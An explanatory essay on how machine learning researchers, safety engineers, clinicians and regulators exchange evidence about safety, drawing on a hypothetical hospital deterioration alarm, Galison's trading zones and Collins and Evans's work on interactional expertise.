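# How translation between machine learning and safety engineering succeeds or fails

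## The groups involved and what each counts as evidence of safety

In machine learning, a computer extracts rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning systems are now used in hospitals, cars and aircraft, so the people who build them have to work with safety engineers, doctors, nurses and government regulators. These groups use different words and methods, and they disagree about what counts as proof. Translation between them means restating one group's knowledge, requirements or results so that another group can act on them correctly. This does not require full agreement. Sociologists of science use the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups with different assumptions still manage a limited exchange. Translation can also fail even when everyone appears to agree.

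The safety engineers involved mostly practise system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) traces safety engineering to the period around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that many losses came from avoidable design flaws.

### A ward alarm and the people who judge it

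In a hypothetical example, a company sells hospitals a program that reads each ward patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood tests every hour. It estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, the chance that the patient will need intensive care within twelve hours. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the program pages a nurse.

The core of the program is a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), uses that word only for the mathematical construct that turns new input data into a prediction. The guidance calls the whole product an "AI-enabled device". During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's output on past patients comes close to the recorded answers, which are called labels. For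 the ward alarm, the label might be "moved to intensive care within twelve hours", yes or no.

A machine learning researcher asks how the model scores on a held-out test, which uses patients whose records the developers kept out of training. This guards against a model that has only memorised its examples. If the test covers 10,000 patients, of whom 500 deteriorated, and the model flagged 450 of those 500, it caught 90 percent. Machine learning papers typically report this kind of result together with a figure for false alarms.

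Safety engineers start with the outcomes they want to prevent. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, begins with losses, such as deaths, injuries, damage or anything else the people concerned would find unacceptable. Harm is a loss that falls on people, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because the engineers cannot control the wind. On the ward, one hazard is "a patient is deteriorating and nobody able to treat the patient knows". "The model misses a patient" is one possible cause of that hazard, and a list of hazards that names components tends to hide the other causes. The engineer then asks what controls each hazard, and whether the control would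 still work at night with two nurses off sick.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines risk in terms of the probability that a hazard becomes reality and the severity of the result. The same hazard can therefore carry a low risk in one hospital and a high risk in another.

Clinicians want to know whether acting on an alert will help this patient. A correct alert doesn't help if a nurse is already treating the patient. Studies of medical models often don't address this question. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reviewed 35 eligible studies and found only two that compared a model both with clinicians and with clinicians working with the model.

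The regulator asks whether the manufacturer has shown what the law requires. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence" that the device is safe and effective. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not count. In its draft guidance for AI products, the FDA recommends test data that developers cannot access and that are independent of the training data, for instance from completely different clinical sites. It also asks for results for subgroups of patients and stresses the performance of the "Human-AI team" over that of the model alone. These recommendations will not bind manufacturers even when the guidance is final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing the guidance a top priority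 for fiscal 2027.

So the 90 percent means something to all four, but only for the researcher does it come close to being the answer.

### Shared words

The groups often use the same words for these different things, which makes translation between them harder. Rismani and colleagues found no agreed definitions of "harm", "failure" and "risk" even within the literature on responsible machine learning.

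Of the terms these groups share, "safety" causes the most confusion. Machine learning researchers often use it to mean that a model withstands disturbed or hostile inputs, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop. Others in AI use it for alignment, the match between a system's goals and human values. System safety engineers mean "freedom from accidents or losses", a definition by Nancy Leveson that Ladkin quotes. Clinicians usually mean that care does the patient no avoidable harm. The FDA considers a device safe when its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, so a safe device may still injure some people.

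Khlaaf objects to the alignment sense in particular. A system that does what its makers intend has met a requirement, and in system safety the analysis of harm starts after that point. In her example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always get into the correct lane and still violate the safety requirement.

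Machine learning researchers commonly use "failure" to mean a wrong output. Engineers use it to mean that a component or system did not perform its intended function under the specified conditions. Clinicians use "failure to rescue" to mean a death after a complication that staff might have treated. The ward alarm missed 50 of the 500 deteriorating patients, which the researcher counts as 50 failures. The engineer counts none if the specification required the alarm to detect 90 percent of these patients. The clinician wants to know how many of the 50 died.

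"Validation" means different things to these groups. In machine learning it often means tuning, where developers compare versions of a model on a set of data and keep the best. In engineering, validation means checking whether the builders made the right system, while verification means checking whether they built it correctly. In medical research, external validation means testing a finished model on data from outside the set that produced it. In its draft, the FDA uses the definition from the device regulations of the time, which required objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use, and tells manufacturers to avoid the word for training and tuning.

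*Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* examined 201 papers on models that diagnose from medical images. It found that 118 used the word only for tuning, 74 only for testing and 9 for both. When a doctor reads "validated on 5,000 scans" in this literature, those scans more likely than not helped to choose the model, and scores on such data tend to be too high. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a review, also reports that the wording made it hard to tell whether a study had used an independent test set.

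"Robust" causes less trouble, perhaps because fewer people outside engineering use it. To a machine learning researcher, a robust model gives the same answer when someone slightly changes the input. To an engineer of autonomous systems, a robust system copes with unexpected situations. A clinician who calls a finding robust usually means it has held up in other hospitals.

### Average performance and worst-case guarantees

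A held-out score is an average, so it can hide poor performance on a small group of patients. Suppose that 20 of the 500 deteriorating patients have pacemakers, so their pulse does not climb as they get worse. The model catches 4 of these 20 and 446 of the other 480. Its score is still 450 out of 500, or 90 percent, even though the alarm is nearly useless for patients with pacemakers. The FDA wants subgroup results for this reason.

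Checking results by subgroup helps only when someone has thought of the relevant subgroup. Rare faults are harder to detect. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that it never appears in an honest test of 10,000 patients is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent.

*Science of Safe AI* contrasts this kind of evidence with a stronger one, the worst-case guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in some range. The standard example is local robustness. If x is a patient's readings and f(x) is the model's decision, the model is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. For the ward alarm, a proof might establish that no combination of small measurement errors in this patient's pulse and blood pressure could change the decision from "page the nurse" to "do nothing". Testing could never establish that,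 because it checks only a sample of the possible readings. Researchers have checked similar properties, which specify the outputs allowed for given inputs, on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

Verification tools are hard to apply to large models and require assumptions about the environment. A proof of local robustness shows only that a model's answer is stable under small changes to its input, so a wrong answer about a patient can be provably robust. The changes covered by these proofs are also usually simpler than real disturbances. The workshop report contrasts the small, bounded changes that researchers apply to images with the rain and fog that real cameras meet. In a hospital, a comparable disturbance would be a blood pressure cuff on the wrong patient.

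Probabilistic guarantees, which show that a property holds with a certain probability, are the more practical alternative. They suit an uncertain world better and are feasible for complex systems. But they can miss rare events, and they rest on assumptions about which inputs the system will receive. Those assumptions can fail without warning when the system is used in a hospital with older patients or a different laboratory. Workshop participants worried, however, that systems built around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that they are less safe. An example would be an alarm that never misses a patient in danger because it pages the nurse about every patient.

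The division between average-case evidence in machine learning and worst-case evidence in system safety is only approximate. Worst-case proofs come largely from formal methods, a branch of computer science, and are usually about the model. Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard concerns worst-case conditions outside the system, such as the wind direction or a short-staffed night shift. A safety engineer could therefore welcome a proof of local robustness and still have most of the analysis left to do.

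### Accidents in which every part works

It is easiest to see why so much would be left in accidents where nothing broke. The Mars Polar Lander had to slow itself with descent engines and cut them at touchdown, which it detected with sensitive sensors on its legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but it was not in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest it may have been left out because the software was not meant to be running at that moment. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. When the false signal arrived, the software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

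The sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements, so the software would have passed a test against those requirements.

Traditional analysis has trouble with such cases because it breaks a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the results. If the ward alarm needs a data feed, a model and a pager, and each works 99.9 percent of the time, then all three work together 0.999³, or about 99.7 percent, of the time. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, and it counts only failures. Suppose the alarm does well and the ward manager reasonably lengthens the time between nurses' rounds. Nurses see patients less often and order fewer blood tests, so the model fills the gap with the last result on file. When a patient gets worse, the model uses yesterday's blood test and no page goes out. Every part worked as designed, so the 0.3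 percent failure estimate doesn't include this case. The model's held-out score doesn't cover it either, because it was measured on records from before the rounds changed.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this argument to AI in general (AUC is a common accuracy score). They argue that benchmark results and robustness to perturbed inputs are properties of a component, and that these are necessary for responsible design but cannot establish safety on their own. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, similarly argue that the technical metrics companies use to manage deployed models leave out the people, rules and decisions around the model.

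A sceptic can reply that something did fail on the lander, because its requirements were flawed. Leveson and Thomas would largely agree, since they blame flaws in the engineering process, so the dispute is partly over what to call a component. They also picked their cases to teach their own method, and the cases show that such accidents happen but not how common they are. Even so, someone has to look for hazards that arise while every component works, and improving a model's score does not identify them. The FDA already expects manufacturers to identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions".

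### Why collaborations fail

Some collaborations fail because the two sides understand a word differently. A hospital may take "validated" to mean that a model was trialled in other hospitals when the developers meant that they had tuned it, and one conversation might fix that. Khlaaf describes a subtler problem, in which AI researchers borrowed techniques from safety engineering without the unwritten knowledge of when each one applies. Some applied methods designed for hardware, which wears out at random and at measurable rates, to software, whose faults are in the design and remain until someone changes it.

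In other cases the groups understand each other but want different things. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards before many famous industrial disasters, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner, although the airliner's version differed in important ways and pilots did not hear of the differences. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to business pressure, though presenting evidence from one setting as evidence for another can also look like a translation error. If they are right, a shared glossary would not have prevented it.

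Translation can also fail because the relevant experts are absent. *Science of Safe AI* has a section on health care and discusses how clinicians must trust and understand a model's decisions. Its participant list gives affiliations at universities, the NSF, NASA and a few companies, but none at a hospital or the FDA. Affiliation is only a rough guide to expertise, and some participants may have worked closely with hospitals. The report also names four communities whose ideas AI safety should combine: human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models (large general-purpose models) and formal methods. Clinicians, regulators and system safety engineers are not among them.

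The three causes call for different remedies, and a rough test can tell them apart. If a full explanation would have changed what people did, they had misunderstood. If they would have done the same thing anyway, the cause was incentives or who had the authority to decide. If nobody present could have given the explanation, the expert was missing. Real cases mix these causes. A company in a hurry has little reason to invite the night nurse, and a seller can benefit from a vague word like "validated" while knowing exactly how the buyer will interpret it.

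## How groups trade results without agreeing on what they mean

Physicists have long worked across a similar divide. Twentieth-century physics had theorists, who worked out laws on paper, experimenters, who tested them, and instrument makers, who built the detectors. Each group had its own journals, conferences, and idea of proof. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison describes theorists who were sure that a particle existed because their equations did not work without it. An experimenter might treat the same prediction as one more curious idea to test in the next run of data. Galison wanted to know how the groups still produced results together.

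Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific communities, the best known, makes it hard to explain how groups can trade results without agreeing on what they mean. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, held that members of a community agree on what exists, how to find out about it and which laws hold. When those agreements change, he argued, words like "mass" change meaning, and nobody can fully translate the old theory into the new one. He had successive communities in mind, such as physicists before and after Einstein. But Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, recalls noticing that theorists and experimenters working at the same time also met Kuhn's tests for separate communities. On Kuhn's account, these colleagues should hardly have been able to talk to each other.

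Physicists in the early 1900s could discuss mass, and agree on what counted as evidence about it, without agreeing on what it was. Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham believed that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Einstein rejected that picture and built his theory on measurements with clocks and rulers. An experimenter named Kaufmann then used marks on photographic plates to measure how electric and magnetic fields bent the paths of fast electrons, and all three theorists accepted that his results bore on their theories. Lorentz thought the results had refuted his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the work well, but he calculated predictions for Kaufmann to test.

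### From a swap to a language

Galison found his explanation in anthropology. He starts with a single local exchange, in which one person trades a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be sacred to one of them and a decoration to the other, but they can still trade because they only have to agree on the swap. He also cites a real case from the Cauca Valley in Colombia, where some peasants secretly had a banknote baptised in place of a child, believing that the note would later return to its owner and bring other notes with it. A landowner sold eggs to one of these peasants for what the landowner saw as ordinary money.

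For the exchange to work, each side sets aside most of what the object means in its own field, leaving what Galison calls a "thin" description. A theorist can use an experimenter's figures for liquid hydrogen without knowing the laboratory routines behind them, and an experimenter can use a formula without knowing its proof.

Groups that trade often also develop a simplified way of talking to outsiders, which Peter Galison calls out-talk. His example is a textbook on quantum field theory that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in two volumes in the 1960s. They wrote the first volume with experimenters in mind, and it consists largely of rules for drawing diagrams, replacing each line with a given factor, and calculating how likely a collision is to end in a certain way. The second volume gives theorists the proofs. The central symbol describes a single particle in the first volume,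 but in the second it stands for a field that can create and destroy particles at any point in space. Readers of either volume can still agree on how light scatters off an electron. Out-talk isn't always easy, since some calculations in the volume for experimenters are more elaborate than the proofs in the other one.

If the trade continues, the shared language may grow from a jargon, which is a handful of common terms, into a pidgin and then a creole. A pidgin combines parts of at least two languages and has its own rules, but people use it only for limited purposes and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Motu traders in what is now Papua New Guinea used a simplified form of their language with outsiders. Colonial police later extended it into "Police Motu", and people eventually used it in radio programmes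 and everyday life. Biochemistry is a creole in this sense, because students can now train in it from the start instead of coming to it from biology or chemistry.

Nothing guarantees this growth. Some pidgins that Koreans and English speakers made during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found a joint field called "neutronics", but that field largely disappeared too.

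Much of what Galison describes is translation in the modest sense of restating a result so that someone else can act on it. He insists that none of it is translation, but he uses the word to mean carrying a whole system of meanings from one language into another.

Galison considers the idea of a trading zone useful only where each group has fairly settled practices of its own, since otherwise there are no distinct parties to trade. Hospital doctors and device regulators clearly meet this condition. AI safety research is a less certain case, because people within it still use "safety" to mean different things.

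### A trade of one number

The smallest trading zone Galison describes involved a single number. Since the late nineteenth century, geometers had tried to count the curves of a given type that fit into certain mathematical spaces. Counting gets harder as the degree of the curve rises. A straight line has degree one, and a conic, such as an ellipse, has degree two. For one space, geometers had found 2,875 curves of degree one and, in 1986, 609,250 of degree two. Two Norwegian mathematicians then used a computer program to work on degree three and had an answer by 1990.

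Meanwhile, string theorists, who model particles as tiny vibrating strings, had found another way to get such counts by calculating how strings scatter. The geometers tried to dismiss them. Within hours, the physicists offered them the counts for degrees three, four, five and even ten.

For degree three the physicists had 317,206,375. The mathematicians had 2,682,549,425, more than eight times as many.

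Each group found the other's methods almost incomprehensible, but both knew that at least one of the two numbers was wrong. The Norwegians soon found an error in their program, and after correcting it they also got 317,206,375.

Two unrelated methods are very unlikely to agree on nine digits by chance, so the geometers now had a strong reason to take the physicists seriously, although they still could not follow the physicists' reasoning. The physicists wanted to understand the spaces in which their strings would exist. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed without any authority ordering the two groups to cooperate, and within a few years they were debating whether to train students in both fields.

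The exchange had an unusual advantage, however, because a count has one correct value and each side could compute it independently. If the geometers had been unable to compute the number, they could only have taken the physicists' figure on trust or ignored it.

### Radar and unequal partners

The second case arose from war and involved far more people. In late 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a laboratory to build radar around a new British device that produced microwaves. Physicists and engineers sat side by side, and one electrical engineer, who had recorded sound for the film company Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, shared a corner with two physicists. An experimental physicist there complained that seminars lacked detail and that colleagues left written reports unread. He thought working in the same group was "far swifter and more painless".

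Radio engineers and physicists needed each other because neither could calculate both correctly and practically what microwaves would do in a circuit. The engineers had good methods for ordinary circuits, but microwaves are about as long as the components, so their energy leaks away and those methods fail. The physicists could start from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but they then had to solve a hard new problem for every shape of metal pipe.

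The engineers used equivalent circuits. To analyse a loudspeaker, for example, they replaced it on paper with a few simple electrical parts that gave the same output for the same input, and ignored everything else about it. Julian Schwinger, a theoretical physicist at the laboratory, learned to do this for microwave components. He and his colleagues calculated the values of the simple parts from Maxwell's equations. Engineers could then use those values in their usual calculations without solving Maxwell's equations each time.

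According to Galison, Schwinger kept the habit after the war. Physicists were struggling with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged matter, because its calculations produced infinities. Schwinger left out the details of very high-energy processes that experiments could not probe, and absorbed their effects into a few adjustable quantities. This procedure, called renormalization, gave finite and precise predictions. The evidence that his radar work influenced it is fairly good, since Schwinger later said so. Galison adds that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in Japan and on the same physics problem, gave similar testimony. But both men were speaking in hindsight, and nobody can know whether they would have found the method without the war.

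### Does trade require equals?

Galison uses the radar case to answer the objection that "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals, when many collaborations are nothing like that. Before the war, radio engineers had much less prestige than theoretical physicists, and the physicists controlled the programme. Yet the engineers' way of calculating became part of the physicists' most abstract theory. Galison compares this with the history of empires, where historians have abandoned the view that London and Paris reshaped their colonies while remaining unchanged themselves.

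He also suggests that unequal partners may contribute different things. Some linguists argue that when unequal groups form a pidgin, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger one the vocabulary. He suspects something similar happened in radar, where the engineers supplied methods of calculation and the physicists supplied terms, though one wartime laboratory is not enough to establish this. He accepts that if one side were powerful enough, it would take nothing from the other and the idea would no longer apply, but he doubts that so complete an imbalance has ever existed.

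His reply shows that unequal groups can trade, but not that they usually do. The radar laboratory was a favourable case because the physicists could not build a working set without the engineers, and bombs were falling on London. Mutual need probably drove their cooperation more than goodwill did. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) say in *Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development* that scientists must see some benefit before they give time to social scientists who join their laboratories. A company that can sell a ward alarm without learning how nurses work has less reason to learn it than Schwinger had to learn about loudspeakers.

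### Four kinds of trading zone

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman published a typology in 2007 that treats power more formally. *New Trading Zones in Contemporary Universities* (Shibarshina, 2019) summarises its two dimensions as how far the groups merge into a single culture with a single language, and how far someone forces them to cooperate. Together these give four ideal types.

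| Type | Cooperation | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-language | Willing | Merge into a new one |
| Fractionated | Willing | Stay separate |
| Subversive | Forced | One overwhelms the other |
| Enforced | Forced | Stay separate |

The AI examples that follow are invented illustrations.

In an inter-language zone, the groups create a creole. Suppose doctors and machine learning researchers at a university start a degree in clinical prediction. After ten years, its graduates have their own journals and use terms that neither parent field used.

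In a fractionated zone, each group keeps its own language, and the two are linked at only a few points. The link may be a boundary object, which is a document or thing that each group adapts to its own work, or interactional expertise, which is fluency in the other field's technical talk. For example, the developers of a ward alarm might share with nurses a one-page list of the patients they have not tested it on. The developers use the list to plan data collection, and the nurses use it to decide when not to rely on a silent pager.

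In an enforced zone, an elite keeps its expertise hidden from the other participants. Hospital managers might buy the alarm and require nurses to answer every page within ten minutes, while the seller keeps the model's inputs and threshold secret. The nurses have to respond to the alarm, but they don't have to learn any machine learning.

A subversive zone changes how the weaker group talks. For example, an AI company might tell its safety engineers to report every hazard as a score on a test set. After a few years, the engineers might no longer discuss hazards that have no score, such as a night shift with too few nurses.

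A project can fit more than one row. The developers and the hospital's managers may cooperate willingly while the nurses have no choice. A project can also move between rows over time. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research*, a 2012 book chapter, reports the pattern that Collins and his colleagues expected: partners begin far apart, become fluent in each other's talk and may eventually merge their languages. It also criticises the typology for tracking these moves without explaining how partners settle the details of an exchange. Galison's account of thin descriptions and out-talk partly explains how they do so.

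### Three predictions for AI projects

The following predictions about AI are inferences, and neither Galison nor the three creators of the typology made them. Evidence even for the original theory was slow to arrive. Rosbach (2010) wrote in *Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone* that researchers had only recently begun to test it.

The case of the curves suggests that a narrow exchange works when both sides can check what they exchange, even if they understand it differently. Suppose the developers of the ward alarm send the doctors a list of twenty patients it missed last month. The doctors see late diagnoses and the developers see gaps in the data, but the doctors can check the list against the patients' charts and the developers can check it by rerunning the model. The checks have to be independent, as they were for the curves. If the hospital only recalculates the alarm's 90 percent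 detection rate from the seller's own test file, it will reproduce any mistake in that file.

*Life in the Trading Zone*, a field study of a marketing company, gives this prediction some indirect support. The company's groups coordinated fast-changing work partly by making it visible and legible to one another. People usually need to see a colleague's work before they can check it, though seeing it isn't always enough. Evidence against the prediction would be exchanges that regularly succeeded even when neither the receiver nor anyone the receiver trusted, such as a regulator, could check what was exchanged.

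By contrast, an exchange is likely to fail when the receiver needs the meaning that the other side left out. The geometers could use the physicists' number without knowing anything about strings, but a nurse who receives a risk estimate of 0.05 needs to know what kind of care the patients in the training data received. The developers trained the model on patients who were receiving normal care, so the number means roughly "unlikely to need intensive care if staff continue as usual". If the nurse takes it to mean that the patient needs little attention and cuts back on checks, the estimate no longer applies. The same problem can arise when a doctor has to use an accuracy figure to decide how to treat someone.

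The prediction covers only misunderstanding, so it does not apply to a nurse who understands the estimate but knowingly cuts back on checks because the ward is short of staff. Conflicting aims can also strain a collaboration. In the bioinformatics group that Rosbach studied, the main tension was between industry and universities rather than between disciplines. Members from industry wanted useful tools, while members from universities valued research and publications.

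Finally, the typology suggests that where one side dominates, it will either hide its expertise inside a sealed product or replace the other side's vocabulary with its own. This prediction may be circular, because the enforced and subversive types are defined in nearly those terms. It is informative only if an observer can identify the dominant side beforehand, for example by asking who wrote the contract and who could refuse to take part. The radar case also suggests an exception when the stronger group needs the weaker one.

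A dominant group can also take part in a trading zone and trade very little. Max Kemman studied projects in which historians worked with computing experts, using 37 interviews, observation at the University of Luxembourg and a questionnaire that drew 173 responses. A review in H-Soz-Kult, an online forum for historians, describes the historians as the dominant side, though the reviewer doubted how confidently one can interpret some of the statements Kemman collected. The historians do not seem to have hidden their expertise or imposed their vocabulary. According to the summary of the findings in C²DH's *Digital History as Trading Zones*, many went on working as before. They often sat far from their computing partners, talked more with other historians and sometimes separated their own work from the shared goal to reduce their risks. Most of the exchange went through a few people Kemman calls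 brokers, who had learned what the computing methods could and could not do and could explain each side's needs to the other.

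## How a person becomes fluent in another field

Brokers like those in Kemman's study have to understand some work they have never done themselves. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who helped create the typology of trading zones, have a theory of how people do this.

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in a field's technical language to make sound judgements in discussion, without necessarily being able to do the work. Surgeons normally have both in surgery. A hospital manager who has spent fifteen years in meetings with surgeons may be able to spot a weak argument for a new operating theatre, but cannot operate. The border between the two kinds of expertise is sometimes unclear. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they still cannot place peer reviewers, who mainly discuss research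 but clearly contribute to it.

### Learning a practice from its talk

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a group needs both a practice and a language, since nobody would have invented the vocabulary of tennis without playing tennis. But an individual, they argue, can come to understand the practice fully from the language alone, by spending enough time among people who talk about it. Although talk cannot teach anyone to serve, a person with this understanding can show it in conversation, for instance by giving sensible answers and judging other people's plans well.

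Collins once illustrated this with talking lions. Their knees do not bend as ours do, so a society of them would not have our idea of a chair. But a cub raised among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak. The nearest real case is Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent. Collins and Evans concede that this is weak evidence, because Sacks was writing for another purpose.

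Talk also passes on knowledge that is hard to get from print. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Other researchers in the field ignored it. An outsider who found it in a library would see an ordinary physics paper, and would have to spend time with those researchers to learn that they didn't take it seriously.

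Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis holds that, in principle, a person with only interactional expertise can become so fluent that no test of language alone could tell them from a practitioner. They state this conjecture strongly so that others will try to refute it.

### An argument about noise

Collins developed these ideas among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. He joined them in the mid-1990s and within a few years was taking part in their technical conversations. LIGO, a project to build detectors with four-kilometre arms, had tried out the technology on a prototype with 40-metre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the physicists needed more basic research on noise, the unwanted disturbances that can hide a signal. In 2000 Collins put Spero's case to LIGO's director, Barry Barish, in a heated argument.

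Barish's answer looked decisive. The prototype had reached a sensitivity of about 10⁻¹⁹, and LIGO needed 10⁻²¹, a hundred times finer. But LIGO's arms were also a hundred times longer, so a disturbance of a given size would matter a hundred times less. If the team could keep the noise as low as in the prototype, LIGO would reach the sensitivity it needed.

In his notes on the transcript, Collins stops at this point and invites readers to work out what he could say next. Someone who has followed every step so far may still have no idea. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which sends escaping laser light back into the detector. Barish said it had not, but that LIGO would need it because longer arms take more light to fill. Collins then asked whether a new configuration could introduce noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it could, but said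 that this would be "technical" noise, which is tedious to remove, and that no unknown "fundamental" noise stood in the way.

Collins could ask his question without calculating anything because he knew that detectors run in different configurations and saw that Barish's argument depended on the difference being harmless. A safety engineer who knew machine learning well might ask a similar question about the ward alarm, such as whether the held-out test used the same data feed as the wards.

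The exchange is a single conversation that Collins selected and annotated himself. He was arguing from a case that a physicist had already made, and he does not say that he won. Barish had to act on his own judgement and answer for it, while Collins says that nothing depended on what he thought. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of the physicists' data analysis for himself, he got into another heated dispute, and he now calls the attempt futile.

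Collins successfully carried at least one result from one group to another. Many people believed that TAMA, a detector in Tokyo, suffered from stray light bouncing off the inside of its beam tube. Collins's host there told him this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without changing the detector's output. At a later conference, LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, repeated the stray-light story to Collins, who described the shaking test and changed Sanders's mind. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, report that Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself. They think it makes no difference, since Sanders had only heard about the test and still understood what it meant.

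### The imitation game

To test fluency more systematically, Collins and Evans adapted the Turing test, in which a judge questions a computer and a person and tries to tell them apart. In their version, the imitation game, the judge belongs to the group whose expertise is being studied and sends questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the same group and answers naturally. The other is an outsider who answers as if they belonged. The judge then tries to identify the outsider. A judge who does no better than chance has found no difference between the outsider's answers and the member's.

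Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour, so the theory predicts that they can pass as people with normal colour vision. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges could not tell the two groups apart. Most people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, have had little contact with people who have it. The theory predicts that they will fail to pass as having it, and judges identified them.

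Collins and Evans then tried to break the strong hypothesis, which they did not really believe, by having people who had been blind since early childhood pose as sighted. One judge asked how accurately a person can tell whether a tennis ball touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind participant replied that tennis players are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. To their surprise, Collins and Evans did not find the hypothesis's limit here either. They accept that the test was imperfect because the participants had once been able to see, although the judges asked only about adult life.

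Collins also played the game and passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time in the physicists' community, did not pass, as Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) point out in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*. The comparison separates knowing about a field from spending time with its experts, though it involves only two people.

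The organisers made the game easier for Collins. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and had the judges concentrate on the substance. Collins had also spent nearly a decade among the physicists. His result shows that a very well-prepared outsider can discuss physics like a physicist when nobody asks for mathematics, but someone on a project to build the ward alarm probably would ask for it.

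A more general weakness of the game is that a judge may fail to spot a pretender simply because the test is poor. In the late 1980s Collins tried to show that women were better than men at catching men who posed as women, but he found no evidence of it. With a better version of the game, he and Evans later showed that judges of both sexes could catch such pretenders more often than chance would explain. The failures of Evans and of people without perfect pitch are important because they show that judges can sometimes tell the difference.

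Neither a pass nor a failure settles the strong hypothesis, because someone who passes may have learned partly by watching or doing, and someone who fails may have had too little contact with the group.

### Objections from both sides

Plaisance and Kennedy think that the imitation game sets too high a standard and rewards the wrong thing. Their main example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and persuaded researchers to change the rules for drug trials. These activists might have failed an imitation game, because they criticised the medical establishment and did not talk like people with scientific training. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and a university post, as the physicists did. Plaisance and Kennedy argue that outsiders are valuable mostly for what they see differently, and the game gives them a reason to hide it. They would return to an early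 definition by Collins and Evans, which requires only that an interactional expert can "interact interestingly" with practitioners.

Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement. They ask anyone who claims this expertise to consider whether they could pass under ideal conditions, and where they would fail. But they refuse to loosen the definition, because it also has to exclude some people. Their example is the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had vivid experiences and a large stake in the question, but they had not spent time among the relevant scientists and could not tell a serious paper from a discredited one.

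Part of this dispute is about who deserves a hearing, and people can deserve one without being fluent in the other field. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, government scientists dealing with contaminated sheep in Cumbria, in northern England, overlooked what local farmers knew about managing them. Collins and his colleagues say that the farmers were experts in sheep farming and did not need to talk like physicists. The scientists needed enough fluency in sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew. Similarly, a night nurse can tell the developers of a ward alarm that staff often enter blood pressure readings an hour late, but the developers have to know enough about ward work to see why this matters.

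Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, criticizes the theory from the opposite direction. He and F. P. A. Lima argue that deep understanding depends on practice, and that nobody has produced an example of expertise gained from talk alone. Even Collins visited the laboratories and saw the equipment. Ribeiro and Lima argue that how well people can understand a practice depends on the kind of contact they have with it.

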